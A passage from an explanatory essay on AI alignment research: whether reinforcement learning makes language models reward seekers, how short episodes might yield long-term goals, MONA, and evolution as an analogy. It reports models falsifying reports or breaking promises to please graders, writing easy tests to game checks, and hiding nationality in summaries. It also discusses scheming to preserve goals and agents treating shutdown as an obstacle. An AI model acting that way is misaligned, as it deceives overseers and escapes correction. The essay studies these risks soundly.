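The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so believing that the grader wanted task completion changed little. The opposite belief made it keep its promise nine times out of ten, even though it had also learned that the company's leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, also showed a small difference for the early checkpoint and a large difference for the late checkpoint.

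The models sometimes gave such reasons themselves. In one example, a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should output an even number and answered 4. The researchers chose this example for its clarity, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning is.

Growing sensitivity to the grader is the best explanation of the o3 results, but they come from a single training run. Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations, including longer reasoning and later checkpoints being better at absorbing the documents, and found that none adequately accounted for the change. The small gaps between the other authorities alone don't rule out better absorption, because a model with no preference between users and a fictional law would show no gap however well it had learned the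 facts.

They also don't test the prediction about variety. The late checkpoint had more training than the early one, and the experiment did not compare varied with narrow training.

### No effect in Olmo 3

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a replication on another model, Olmo 3, that found no such shift. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

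Several differences might explain this. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning may have been too short or too narrow to spread a general strategy. Its starting point also differed, because it had already trained on example answers and on comparisons between better and worse answers. That training could have made following the user more common than reasoning about the grader, and the Beam rule would then favor following the user. A weaker model might also fail to apply facts from the documents to its task, and the test would then show no gap even if it had learned to please its grader.

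*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* reports that about three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled how often a 32-billion-parameter version of the model mentioned that it might be in an evaluation. This finding is compatible with the null result, because a model can notice a test without trying to please the grader.

The replication was a project for a training course, much smaller than the o3 study, but it is still a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seeking. To test the role of task variety directly, researchers could start models from the same checkpoint, give them the same number of attempts on 1, 10 or 100 kinds of task, and compare the results.

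### Whether reward is what trained agents aim at

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is a signal that updates whatever thinking led to the rewarded action, and is not the optimization target of trained agents. In his view, an agent rewarded for walking to a piece of cheese becomes more likely to walk to cheese. It comes to value reward itself only if thoughts about reward helped produce the actions that training strengthened. Earlier writers had often assumed that a reinforcement learning agent would want reward almost by definition.

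The Price equation supports Turner's account of the mechanism, because training cannot select for thoughts about reward in an agent that never has them, such as the maze agent. But a language model's pretraining data includes text about graders, and coding tasks often contain clues about how the grader will score the work. The model can therefore have thoughts about the grader, which reward can strengthen.

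Changing o3's beliefs about the grader produced a 78-point gap, which suggests that training gave it more than a collection of habits for particular tasks, at least for the tasks in the experiment. If o3 had only such habits, its beliefs about the grader should have made little difference. The gap doesn't show that o3 wants reward in every situation. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular range of situations, and a model may think about graders in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

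The behavioral selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research proposed in 2025, falls between these views. It predicts that training favors a pattern of thinking to the extent that the resulting behavior gets the pattern selected, and that the outcome also depends on how likely each pattern was beforehand. These two factors are roughly the advantage and frequency terms of the Beam rule. The model allows for a shift toward pleasing the grader in o3 and for none in Olmo 3, but predicting which will happen requires estimates of both factors.

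Mallen's Redwood Research essay *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is one of several motivations that training would favor equally. One agent might want a high score, another might want training to reinforce its current behavior, and a third might want influence after training. All three would try to satisfy the grader during training. The o3 experiment can't distinguish these motivations, because its definition covers models that want approval either for its own sake or as a means to something else.

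Redwood Research also considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise. Inoculation prompting is one technique that might prevent them. The training prompt tells the model it may exploit flaws in the grading, so a model that follows instructions can earn as much reward as one that cares only about the grader.

Adding varied levels may not help here as it did with coins and keys, because a model that aims to please its grader loses reward only when it mispredicts what the grader will reward. Højmark and colleagues warn that training on those mistakes may correct the model's beliefs about what earns reward without changing its aim.

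## Whether short training episodes can produce goals about the distant future

Most training episodes last minutes or hours, but many of the goals people hope or fear AI will have concern results years away. A model that aims to please its grader may have no further goal after it receives the grade.

An agent might train by fixing an online shop's software in hour-long episodes. At the end of each episode, a program gives it a point for every bug it has fixed. The agent's reward horizon is one hour, since nothing that happens later affects its training. Its goal horizon is how far in the future a result can be and still influence its choices. If the trained agent leaves some bugs unfixed so it can write notes to keep the shop running a year later, its goal horizon is at least a year.

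*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) analyzes at length whether AI systems might fake good behavior during training. It examines how a system's goals could come to extend further into the future than the period over which training rewards it.

### The argument against distant goals

The training program updates the agent's weights using only the points from that hour, so whether the shop thrives or fails a year later cannot affect the updates. Two agents that do the same things during the hour receive the same updates, even if only one of them would act to protect the shop's future. Reward therefore does not favor that agent over the other.

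Pursuing distant goals can also reduce reward. Suppose the agent fixes ten bugs in an hour, or eight if it spends 12 minutes on notes for next year. GRPO gives the attempts with notes a below-average score, so the agent learns to write fewer notes. Carlsmith describes a more extreme case: a model has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem and spends them writing a letter urging the world to solve it within a century. Training would penalize the letter even if it made an eventual solution more likely.

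This is a good reason to expect short episodes will not reliably produce distant goals, but it does not rule them out. If the two agents behave identically in training, reward does not favor the short-sighted one either. The penalty for writing notes applies only when the agent has a chance to trade present reward for later results and takes it. If such chances are rare, training may not correct the behavior, as with the agents that kept collecting useless keys. Carlsmith uses "slack" to mean the room training leaves for behavior that earns less reward than it could.

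Developers can reduce this room by building the trade-off into many episodes. Carlsmith expects this to work best before the model understands that it is in training. A model that does understand might fix all ten bugs because it expects that training would otherwise remove its long-term goal. Carlsmith calls this scheming if the model does it to gain power later for itself or other AI systems.

### Learners that were less short-sighted than intended

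The argument also assumes that developers know the reward horizon. Carlsmith warns that what they call an episode may be shorter than the period over which training selects behavior. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
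|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor to zero so that the agents would learn only from the current reward. Agents trained with an ordinary policy gradient learned to defect, as intended.

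The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents at once and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. The program ranked agents by their reward in a single round, but agents that had been cooperating tended to enter that round already benefiting from their previous move. In a separate test, agents also learned to cooperate when the outer selection process maximized total reward over several rounds, but not when it counted only one round.

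Q-learning produced cooperation without an outer process. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time, even with a discount factor of zero. Q-learning averages the rewards received for each move, and an agent that tends to repeat its moves mostly cooperates after cooperating and defects after defecting. If 90% of cooperative moves follow cooperation and 90% of defections follow defection, cooperating earns an average of −0.1 and defecting −0.4. Cooperating therefore has the higher average, even though defecting would have earned more in every round.

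Krueger and colleagues reduced the problem by moving agents between copies of the environment, so that the next agent to arrive benefited from the previous one's cooperation. In most settings, this brought cooperation close to its level under ordinary training, but it did not work in a simulated news recommendation system. There, population-based training selected for accurate predictions of users' clicks, and users' interests shifted faster and further than under ordinary training.

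These experiments show that a reward horizon can be longer than its designers intended. They are weak evidence about goals, because each policy in the policy gradient experiments was a single number that set the chance of defecting and could not represent the future.

Developers could lengthen the shop agent's reward horizon in the same way. If a company trained 50 agents on one-hour tasks and kept the five whose shops did best over the following year, it would be selecting for yearly results. Carlsmith expects that in many cases this outer selection would be much weaker than the updates within training. It also can't reach past the end of the training process, so a process that runs for six months can't select for anything that happens later.

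### How a longer goal could arise anyway

The shop agent might learn a goal with no time limit, such as "keep the shop working." During training, this goal could lead to the same behavior as "fix bugs within the hour." Carlsmith suggests that goals may lack time limits by default, because a model can learn to solve a problem without learning a goal that applies only until the episode ends.

The agent may measure time in clicks or tokens instead of hours. If its training tasks have a budget of 100 clicks, it might learn to finish within 100 clicks. If each click later takes a day because the agent has to wait for people to reply, the same goal covers more than three months. Carlsmith thinks this mismatch makes goals that outlast the episode somewhat more likely. However, some goals concern only the action itself. An agent that wants its answer to be honest need not care about the answer's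 later effects.

Language models also have a source of long-range aims that the maze agent lacked, since their pretraining text describes people who save for retirement, plan companies and worry about their grandchildren. A model could learn to imitate such concerns before reinforcement learning begins. It would then keep them unless training on one-hour rewards removed them.

Developers sometimes deliberately encourage models to care about the distant future. Carlsmith points out that a company wants its model to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb would not go off for a decade. Training can reward the refusal immediately, but the model might learn a rule against helping with bombs without learning to care about what happens in ten years.

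A model that can plan might also extend a familiar goal further into the future by reasoning about it. It could start with habits that help it fix bugs, consider what they have in common, and conclude that it wants the shop to work permanently. It could easily plan over this longer time span if its planning ability works equally well for any goal, but it may plan badly over a year if its skills are largely habits suited to one-hour tasks. Reflection also doesn't necessarily lengthen goals. Carlsmith notes that people who reflect on their values often still choose short-term goals.

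In these cases the distant goal survives because it barely reduces reward. It could also help earn reward, if a model with a distant goal tries harder to score well in order to gain influence later. Training might then strengthen that goal. Carlsmith doubts that small weight changes could easily turn a short-term goal into such a distant one. Making an agent care about slightly more than an hour, instead of one hour, would probably not give it a reason to scheme, so there may be no series of small steps that each increase reward.

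Even if training produced a scheming model, reward would have little influence over the model's ultimate goals, because many distant goals would lead to the same effort to score well. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with observing that the content of the model's goals might then "float around" as training continued, for example from making paperclips to making staples. Developers could get an agent with goals about the very distant future without any control over what those goals were.

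Longer episodes would only partly change the argument. An agent trained on month-long tasks would still get no reward for results a century later. But it would have more practice at predicting and planning for later consequences, and Carlsmith tentatively suggests that this would make it easier to acquire a goal about outcomes more than a month away.

### Chaining short problems

An agent can act effectively on a distant goal only if it can carry out long plans. Long tasks consist of short ones, and *h1* tested whether skill at the short ones is enough. It linked grade-school mathematics problems so that each answer supplied a number in the next problem. The model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, received a reward only for the final answer. The table shows its accuracy on chains of different lengths after several kinds of training.

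| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 5 problems | 8 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 3.6% | 0% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Chains that grow from one to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 9.8% | 2.2% |

An untrained model solved 82.8% of single problems but only 35.1% of pairs. If its mistakes were independent, it would have solved 68.5% of pairs. More practice on single problems barely helped. The researchers conclude that long chains require additional skills, such as keeping track of intermediate results.

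Training on gradually longer chains did teach some of these skills. Each stage also made reward less sparse in the next. For example, training on chains of up to three problems raised accuracy on chains of four from 6.7% to 15.6%. The final model did better than the original on chains of six to eight problems, which it had never trained on, and its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 5.1% to 10.5%.

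Skill can therefore extend beyond the length of the training tasks, though it did so only weakly in this experiment. The experiment did not test whether goals extend too, because the prompt specified what the model should solve. It does suggest that a goal about the distant future, picked up from one-hour tasks, might have little effect at first but more as the agent learned to handle longer plans.

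### Persistence and wanting

Soares (2023) argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that skill at long tasks and goal-directed behavior are closely connected. Long projects run into unforeseen obstacles. An agent that changed targets after each obstacle would rarely finish, so a successful agent has to keep returning to the same target. Soares calls this "wanting" in the behaviorist sense, which describes what the agent does without assuming anything about its feelings.

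An agent may learn goals other than the one its developers trained for. Soares expects a tangle of goals that accompanied success in training. An agent that is good at getting around obstacles might then treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

This argument is a stronger reason to expect goals that last as long as the task than goals that outlast it. An agent that spends a year building a bridge has to keep aiming at a finished bridge for that year, but it could be indifferent to what happens to the bridge afterward. The persistence may also come from outside the model. For example, a language agent that keeps rereading a written plan can work through a long project as a series of short tasks, and replacing the plan would redirect it.

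A critical review posted below the essay adds that an agent can want both to finish a long task and to act with integrity, and that the desire to act with integrity can prevail when the two conflict. Which desire prevails depends on what training strengthened, and the essay does not address this.

### Measuring how far ahead a model looks

*Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) found that seven language models from three families represent the time span of a task on a roughly logarithmic scale, so the step from one hour to ten hours is about as large as the step from one month to ten months. This shows that models encode a task's time span, but not that they are motivated by results that far in the future.

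Temporal preference, or how much the value an agent places on an outcome depends on when it occurs, is closer to a goal horizon. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) examines whether such preferences can be found inside a model and whether they influence its behavior. Finding such a preference would not show that short episodes had produced it, because it could also come from pretraining.

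A more direct experiment would train identical copies of one model on the same tasks, but reward one for results over an hour, another for results over a day and a third for results over a month. Researchers could then offer each copy a choice between fixing a bug now and preventing a failure at some later date. The latest date for which a copy gave up the immediate fix would measure its goal horizon. Comparing the copies' choices with the original model's would separate the effect of the rewards from what the model had already learned from text.

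### Replacing later rewards with a forecast

People may want an agent to act with the future in mind without giving it a long reward horizon. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a way to do this, which they call Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. For each action, the agent tries to maximize

immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer's approval reflects how useful they expect the action to be later. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, the method never credits an action with rewards that arrive after later actions. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer recognizes as useful. If the overseer's forecasts were perfect, they would serve the same function as the ideal potential in reward shaping.

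In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for tests that were valid and correct, and later for code that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, so poor code could score well. With MONA and the same rewards, it scored lower in training, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. Both models tried writing easy tests during training, but only ordinary reinforcement learning credited those tests with the later reward for passing them.

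In a second experiment, the model had to summarize a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decide on the application from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more favorably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. Changing the nationality in the application greatly reduced this model's performance but had little effect on the model trained with MONA.

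Farquhar and colleagues varied the reward horizon in a small gridworld. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, but it could earn more reward by first blocking a camera with a box and then pushing both boxes in. With accurate forecasts, an agent that learned from one step at a time did the task as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers made the forecasts less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task.

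These results support the claim that training does not select for plans whose benefits come after the reward horizon. They also show that an agent can do useful preparation without being rewarded for the preparation's eventual results. But the language model experiments had only two steps, so they provide little evidence about goals a year away.

The source of the forecast also matters. In a variation of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The trained model again learned to convey nationality through tone, because approval depended on the summary's actual consequences. MONA therefore requires the overseer to judge in advance whether a plan looks good.

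An agent trained this way might learn to care about the future, or only about pleasing the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that their method removes the incentive to influence later rewards, but the agent still has an incentive to influence its current approval, for example by making a bad plan sound promising. They also note that a model may pursue longer schemes for reasons that did not come from its reinforcement learning, such as a character it acquired elsewhere.

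MONA can discourage a good plan when the overseer fails to recognize its value. In a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer who judged moves in advance would probably have discouraged it. Farquhar and colleagues present MONA as preparation for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate, and do not recommend it for current systems.

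### Outcomes that arrive too late

Some results take too long to use as rewards. A company that wanted to train the shop agent on profit ten years later could run thousands of shops at the same time, but it would still have to wait a decade for each round of results, or a century for ten rounds. It therefore has to base the reward on something it can measure sooner, or on someone's judgment about what will happen.

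Christiano (2019) argues in *What failure looks like* that machine learning improves our ability to "get what we can measure," and that the goals easiest to measure tend to be those with quick results. For example, this week's sales are easier to measure than customers' trust in ten years. An agent trained to increase sales might advertise misleading discounts that raise sales now but damage that trust. He expects that as such systems take over more of the economy, the pursuit of measurable goals could crowd out more important ones and cause a slow catastrophe.

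This scenario could happen even if every agent cares only about this week's numbers, because nobody has been able to train them on the outcomes people want. A short goal horizon protects against some kinds of scheming but does not prevent this problem.

Rewarding a model based on forecasts of long-term results helps only as far as the forecasts are accurate. Carlsmith gives the example of a company that rewards a model for actions likely to make the company successful in three years. The overseer may be able to tell that a plan will be profitable but not that it will harm other people. Training would then reward profitable plans equally whether or not they cause harm, while a reward based on the actual results could differ between them. An agent that learned to care about the long term from such forecasts might acquire a goal the company never intended.

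For some purposes, people can supply the long-term aim themselves. Carlsmith argues that checking a plan is often easier than producing one. Someone who doesn't know how to earn a billion dollars legally within a year might still recognize a workable plan and ask for the next step as circumstances change. Much of the research needed to make AI safe may not require systems with goals about the distant future either, because finding bugs, running short experiments and testing security all produce results that people can evaluate soon afterward.

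## Evolution, reproductive success and human drives

Training an AI on results that take ten years to arrive would be impractically slow, but natural selection has always worked with similarly long delays. It favors genes whose carriers leave more descendants, and the count of a person's descendants isn't complete until their life is over. By then the person has made an enormous number of choices, and the count doesn't show which ones affected it.

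Natural selection favors traits that increase inclusive genetic fitness, which counts an individual's own reproduction and its effects on the reproduction of relatives, with each relative weighted by relatedness (1/2 for a full sibling, 1/8 for a first cousin). People want food, comfort, sex, friends and the well-being of their children, but hardly anyone tries to maximize inclusive fitness. Some AI researchers see this as a warning that training for one objective can produce a system that pursues a different one.

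### One result per lifetime

Selection can use such a sparse signal because it acts on many lives over many generations. Suppose people leave two surviving children on average, with a variance of 2, and a gene variant raises the average by 1%, to 2.02. If we compared 10,000 carriers with 10,000 other people, the typical difference due to chance would be 0.02 children, as large as the variant's effect, so we could learn almost nothing about the variant from one family's size. But the advantage compounds over generations. In a simple model, a variant that starts in 1 person in 10,000 and isn't lost by chance reaches about two thirds of the population after 1,000 generations.

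No individual can learn this way. Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, argue that many effects of behavior on fitness emerge only over several generations, so nobody can observe them in one lifetime. Their main example is helping relatives. W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that selection favors helping a relative when

C < rB

where C is the cost to the helper's own reproduction, B is the benefit to the relative's, and r is their relatedness. Suppose a woman could help her brother in a way that costs her 3 units and gives him 4. Since r is 1/2, the benefit counts for only 2, and selection favors refusing. Nothing she can see afterward shows whether she helped too much or too little.

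Her family's advice would also mislead her, because her mother and brother would both urge her to give help that lowers her inclusive fitness. Her mother is equally related to both children, so selection favors a mother who encourages the help whenever C is less than B, which holds here because 3 is less than 4. Selection favors a brother who encourages it whenever half of C is less than B, which also holds.

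A birth is easy to observe, but it is a poor teaching signal. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, cite an estimate that a random sexual encounter has about a 2% chance of leading to a successful birth. The birth comes about nine months later. An animal that had no interest in sex and was rewarded only by births would face both an exploration problem and a credit assignment problem.

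### Drives that give frequent feedback

Genes can influence behavior by building a body that detects certain things and a brain that finds them pleasant or unpleasant, without passing on any knowledge of fitness. *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a taste bud as a molecular sensor connected to reinforcement circuitry. Sugar on the tongue makes a person want to eat similar food again. This feedback arrives within seconds, whereas any effect on the number of grandchildren takes decades.

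Other drives work in a similar way.

| Drive | When feedback arrives | Usual benefit to ancestors | Where the two can separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger and taste | Several times a day | Enough energy to survive | Abundant sweets |
| Pain | Almost immediately | Avoiding injury | Refusing a useful injection |
| Sexual desire | During courtship and sex | Children | Contraception |
| Attachment | Whenever a child is near or in distress | Children who survive | Devotion to a pet |

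These drives are dense rewards, and each is a proxy for reproductive success. Selection acted on them only in the conditions our ancestors lived in. A sweet tooth led our ancestors to ripe fruit when calories were scarce, but today it can lead to overeating and poor health. Yudkowsky argues that the taste bud's evolutionary history explains why it exists, but does not make it respond to a food's current effect on reproduction.

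Curiosity appears to be a built-in drive too. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) reviews evidence that hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to do so. Monkeys press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Animals don't seem to learn to value exploring because it leads to food, as an agent might learn to value keys because they open chests. Infants explore soon after birth, before they could have learned much about what it leads to. Learned rewards also tend to lose their effect once they stop predicting the original reward, whereas exploration keeps its appeal.

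A drive for inclusive genetic fitness would have needed something to detect, but no sense organ responds to how many copies of one's genes will exist in the future. A brain could in principle have worked this out by reasoning, but our ancestors had no concept of genes, and nobody had the necessary theory until the twentieth century. As the Price equation implies, selection can make a variant more common only after it appears, and a brain that both understood and desired inclusive fitness would have been more than a small change from any brain that existed.

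A desire for children was much easier for selection to produce, because people can see, hear and hold babies. Many people do have this desire. The remaining puzzle is why selection did not make it their only desire, leaving them to work out for themselves that they need to eat to have children.

### Why eating feels good

Samuelson and Swinkels answer with a model in which an agent accepts or rejects an option, such as eating some food. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce. Its probability is p if the agent eats and q if it doesn't, so the best rule is to eat whenever p is greater than q. The agent can only estimate these probabilities. It gets a utility of 1 from success and an additional utility y from eating, so it eats whenever

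y + estimate of p − estimate of q > 0

If the agent's estimates make the best possible use of its information, y should be zero, and the agent should value only success. If they don't, selection generally favors some other value of y. Suppose the agent always underestimates p by 0.1. When the true probabilities are 0.90 with the food and 0.85 without it, the agent estimates 0.80 and 0.85 and refuses the food. Setting y to 0.1 corrects this mistake, and the agent still refuses dangerous food for which p is only 0.60.

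The pleasure of eating therefore makes up for the agent's incomplete understanding of the benefits of food. An agent that fully understood them would need no extra reason to eat. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that mutations can relatively easily increase an animal's taste for carrots slightly, but that giving it knowledge of vitamin A is vastly harder. The animal also can't learn the connection between particular nutrients and healthy births quickly enough by trial and error.

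They also mention a complementary argument by the economist Arthur Robson that resembles the problem of sparse reward. An individual has few descendants, so an agent that valued only descendants would have too small a sample to learn from. An agent that values particular nutrients gets many more results to learn from. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, an SFU seminar abstract, describes the resulting division of labor, in which a long evolutionary history has established that food is useful and the individual knows where to find it. A built-in desire for food combines the two kinds of knowledge.

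In the model, a fixed bonus for eating works perfectly only if the agent's errors are always the same size. When the errors vary with the situation, a bonus that also varies can work better. Samuelson and Swinkels use this to explain temptation. If people judge whether to go hunting more reliably than whether they can afford to skip a meal, selection may favor a stronger pull toward food that is already within reach. A person might then easily decide not to buy cashews but struggle to ignore a bowl of them on the table.

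### Simulated evolution of rewards

*Learning and evolution*, a review, observes that an animal's senses indicate only very indirectly how well it is doing, and suggests that evolution may be able to turn this sensory information into an internal reinforcement signal. David Ackley and Michael Littman had tested the idea in 1991 with simulated creatures that searched for food and avoided predators. Each creature inherited two neural networks, one that chose its actions and one that rated its current situation as good or bad. Changes in this rating served as the reward for training the first network. The rating network stayed fixed during a creature's life and changed only through mutation and inheritance.

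The researchers did not design a reward for the creatures. Populations whose ratings led their members to learn harmful behavior tended to die out. Populations survived longer with both evolution and learning than with either alone.

Singh and colleagues studied which rewards help an agent most. They defined fitness as the amount of food an agent ate in its lifetime. A program tried many reward functions, let agents learn from each one, and selected the function whose agents had the highest average fitness. The program used fitness only to compare reward functions, not to train the agents.

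In the first experiment, an agent lived in a grid of 36 squares with boxes in two of the corners. A closed box always contained food. When the agent opened it, the food was available for one step and then escaped. An open box closed again with a probability of 0.1 per step. The boxes' locations changed only between lifetimes. In one version, there was no food during the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life.

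The search covered 54,000 reward functions based on whether the agent was hungry and which boxes were open. The best function for the version with the late food supply gave 0.5 or 0.3 for having just eaten, −0.01 for being hungry just after opening a box, and −0.05 for being hungry at other times. Opening a box therefore reduced the penalty for hunger, even if the box was empty. Agents with this reward "played" with the boxes during the first half of their lives, so they already knew how to reach and open them when food appeared. They ate more over their lifetimes than agents with the best reward based on eating alone.

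Agents trained with the best reward also learned to run back and forth between the boxes and eat from both. Agents rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box for it to close. Some other reward functions made agents open boxes even more often, but these agents neglected to eat the food. Rewarding an intermediate step helped only when that reward was the right size relative to the reward for eating.

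In the second experiment, the agent searched three dead-end corridors for a worm, which it could see only when it was on the same square. After it ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent planned as though its current observation contained everything relevant, so it couldn't take into account which corridors it had just checked.

The reward combined eating with variety. An action earned the variety reward if the agent had not taken it recently from the same square. The table gives the average number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

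| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on variety | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent moved at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best combination found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating typically ate one worm and got stuck. Its model of the world led it to expect food where it had found food before, but new worms never appeared where it had just eaten. Random movement avoided this trap, and a reward for variety produced a systematic search. The best combination still included some reward for eating, without which the agent would have had little reason to eat a worm when it found one.

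These agents earned far more fitness when they were rewarded mainly for something else, because of their limitations. An agent that remembered which corridors it had checked would have had less need for a reward for variety. Singh and colleagues note that in the first experiment, an agent with enough time and a suitable learning method could have learned the best behavior from a simple reward for eating.

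Potential-based shaping would not have solved the second problem. It leaves the best policy unchanged, and the planning agent was already following the best policy for finding food according to its faulty model. The agent needed a reward that persistently changed its behavior.

The experiments show how selection could favor drives other than a desire for reproductive success. They are weaker evidence about how human drives arose, because the researchers chose which features a reward could depend on and used a computer search instead of biological evolution. They also measured fitness only in the kinds of environment used in the search. In a different environment, such as one with a permanent supply of worms in one corridor, an agent with a taste for variety would keep roaming and might eat less than an agent that cared only about food.

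### The inference to AI

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues compared evolution to the training of an AI system to explain why a trained system's goals might differ from the objective its training optimized. Evolution is an optimization process that produced humans, who plan toward goals of their own. Training is also an optimization process, and it may produce a system that plans toward goals.

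Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on the comparison more heavily in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a trained system's eventual preferences are hard to predict from what its training rewarded. Someone who knew only that selection had favored finding energy-rich food would probably not have predicted that people would want ice cream, let alone sweeteners with no calories. Similarly, they argue, an AI trained to be helpful could end up wanting strange things only loosely connected to helpfulness in its training.

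Human evolution shows that an optimization process can produce a capable planner whose goals differ from the process's objective. Because this is a single case, we can infer little from it about how often this happens. Whether it is evidence that the same outcome is likely for AI depends on how closely training resembles evolution.

### Genomes and policies

The main objection is that evolution and gradient descent change different things. Selection changes genomes, and the human genome has about 3 billion DNA letters, or at most about 750 megabytes of information. A human brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections, so the genome can't specify them one by one. It builds a learning system with certain drives, and the brain then learns most of its particular skills and desires from experience. Gradient descent adjusts the policy's weights directly, many times during training.

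Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, argued in 2021 that a better comparison matches the genome with the code developers write, including the reward function, and a person's lifetime with a training run. Hunger and pain correspond to the reward function. The AI researcher Quintin Pope made a related argument about ice cream in essays from 2022 and 2023. People who like ice cream have eaten it and found it rewarding. Nobody alive today grew up in the ancestral environment, so they did not learn to pursue one thing there and then pursue a distorted version of it in a modern environment.

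The experiments by Singh and colleagues illustrate this objection. The program selected a reward function based on fitness, but the agents learned from the selected reward. An agent that roamed for variety had learned to do what it was rewarded for, so its behavior is not an example of goal misgeneralization.

This makes evolution weaker evidence about what gradient descent will do to a policy, but it does not show that policies trained directly on an objective will adopt that objective. The agents that collected useless keys and ran past coins learned proxies even though gradient descent adjusted their weights directly. Those experiments are much smaller in scale than human evolution, but they are closer to the training process in question.

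Evolution remains relevant to how developers choose rewards. If the intended objective is too sparse to learn from, they may replace it with more frequent rewards, as selection did with hunger and OpenAI did with gold in Dota. The learner may then acquire goals that fit those rewards. Byrnes's comparison doesn't guarantee safety either, since someone still has to write a reward function that leads the learner to the intended values.

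A second difference is that our ancestors lacked the concept of genetic fitness, whereas a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about honesty, helpfulness and what people want before reinforcement learning begins. Reward can strengthen a model's existing tendency to act on these ideas. But understanding an objective doesn't by itself make someone want it. For example, biologists have understood inclusive fitness since the 1960s, but few seem to have made maximizing it their main goal.

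Developers can also train a system in situations where they expect a proxy to fail. Natural selection has no foresight, so it could not prepare humans for contraception in this way.

### Contraception and the number of children

Another objection is that humans have succeeded by evolution's standard. There were probably only a few million people before farming, and there are now more than 8 billion. Many people want children and make great sacrifices for them. On this view, the outcome might be acceptable if an AI served its developers' objective as well as humans have served reproduction.

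However, population size measures the results of human behavior, not what people aim at. Farming and medicine let more children survive, and parents' love for their children was reason enough to use both. Similarly, the foraging agent ate hundreds of worms while earning most of its reward from variety. To identify the objective, we need situations where the drives and reproductive success favor different choices.

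Contraception lets people satisfy sexual desire without having children. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that women worldwide were having 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990. In more than half of all countries, the figure was below 2.1, roughly what a population needs to replace itself. In South Korea it was 0.75 in 2024. At that rate, each generation is a little over a third the size of the one before.

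Low fertility alone doesn't prove that people have stopped pursuing reproductive success. Housing and childcare are expensive, and some people can't find a partner or can't conceive. In some conditions, having fewer children and investing more in each could also lead to more grandchildren. But many people who could afford another child decide against it because they want time, money or freedom for other things. Sperm donation is a clearer test, since it could give a man many genetic children without the cost of raising them, and few men donate for that reason.

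People who use contraception usually know that it prevents births, and use it for that reason. Correcting a mistaken belief would not change their choice, so contraception doesn't fit the idea that people pursue fitness and merely misjudge how to achieve it. KataGo's failure was of that kind, because it was playing to win but misevaluated rings of stones.

Many couples who have only one or two children want them very much, so the fertility figures don't show that people are indifferent to children. Adoptive parents also love children who don't carry their genes. Attachment to children is a real goal that overlaps with reproductive success, but people can satisfy it without having as many descendants as possible. The evidence therefore supports a gap between human goals and genetic fitness, but it doesn't show that everything selection favored has stopped motivating people.

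The gap may not be permanent, either. If genes affect how much people want children, selection now favors a stronger desire for them where contraception is widely available. But the contraceptive pill has been in use only since about 1960, or two to three generations. The variant with a 1% advantage in the earlier example needed about 1,000 generations.
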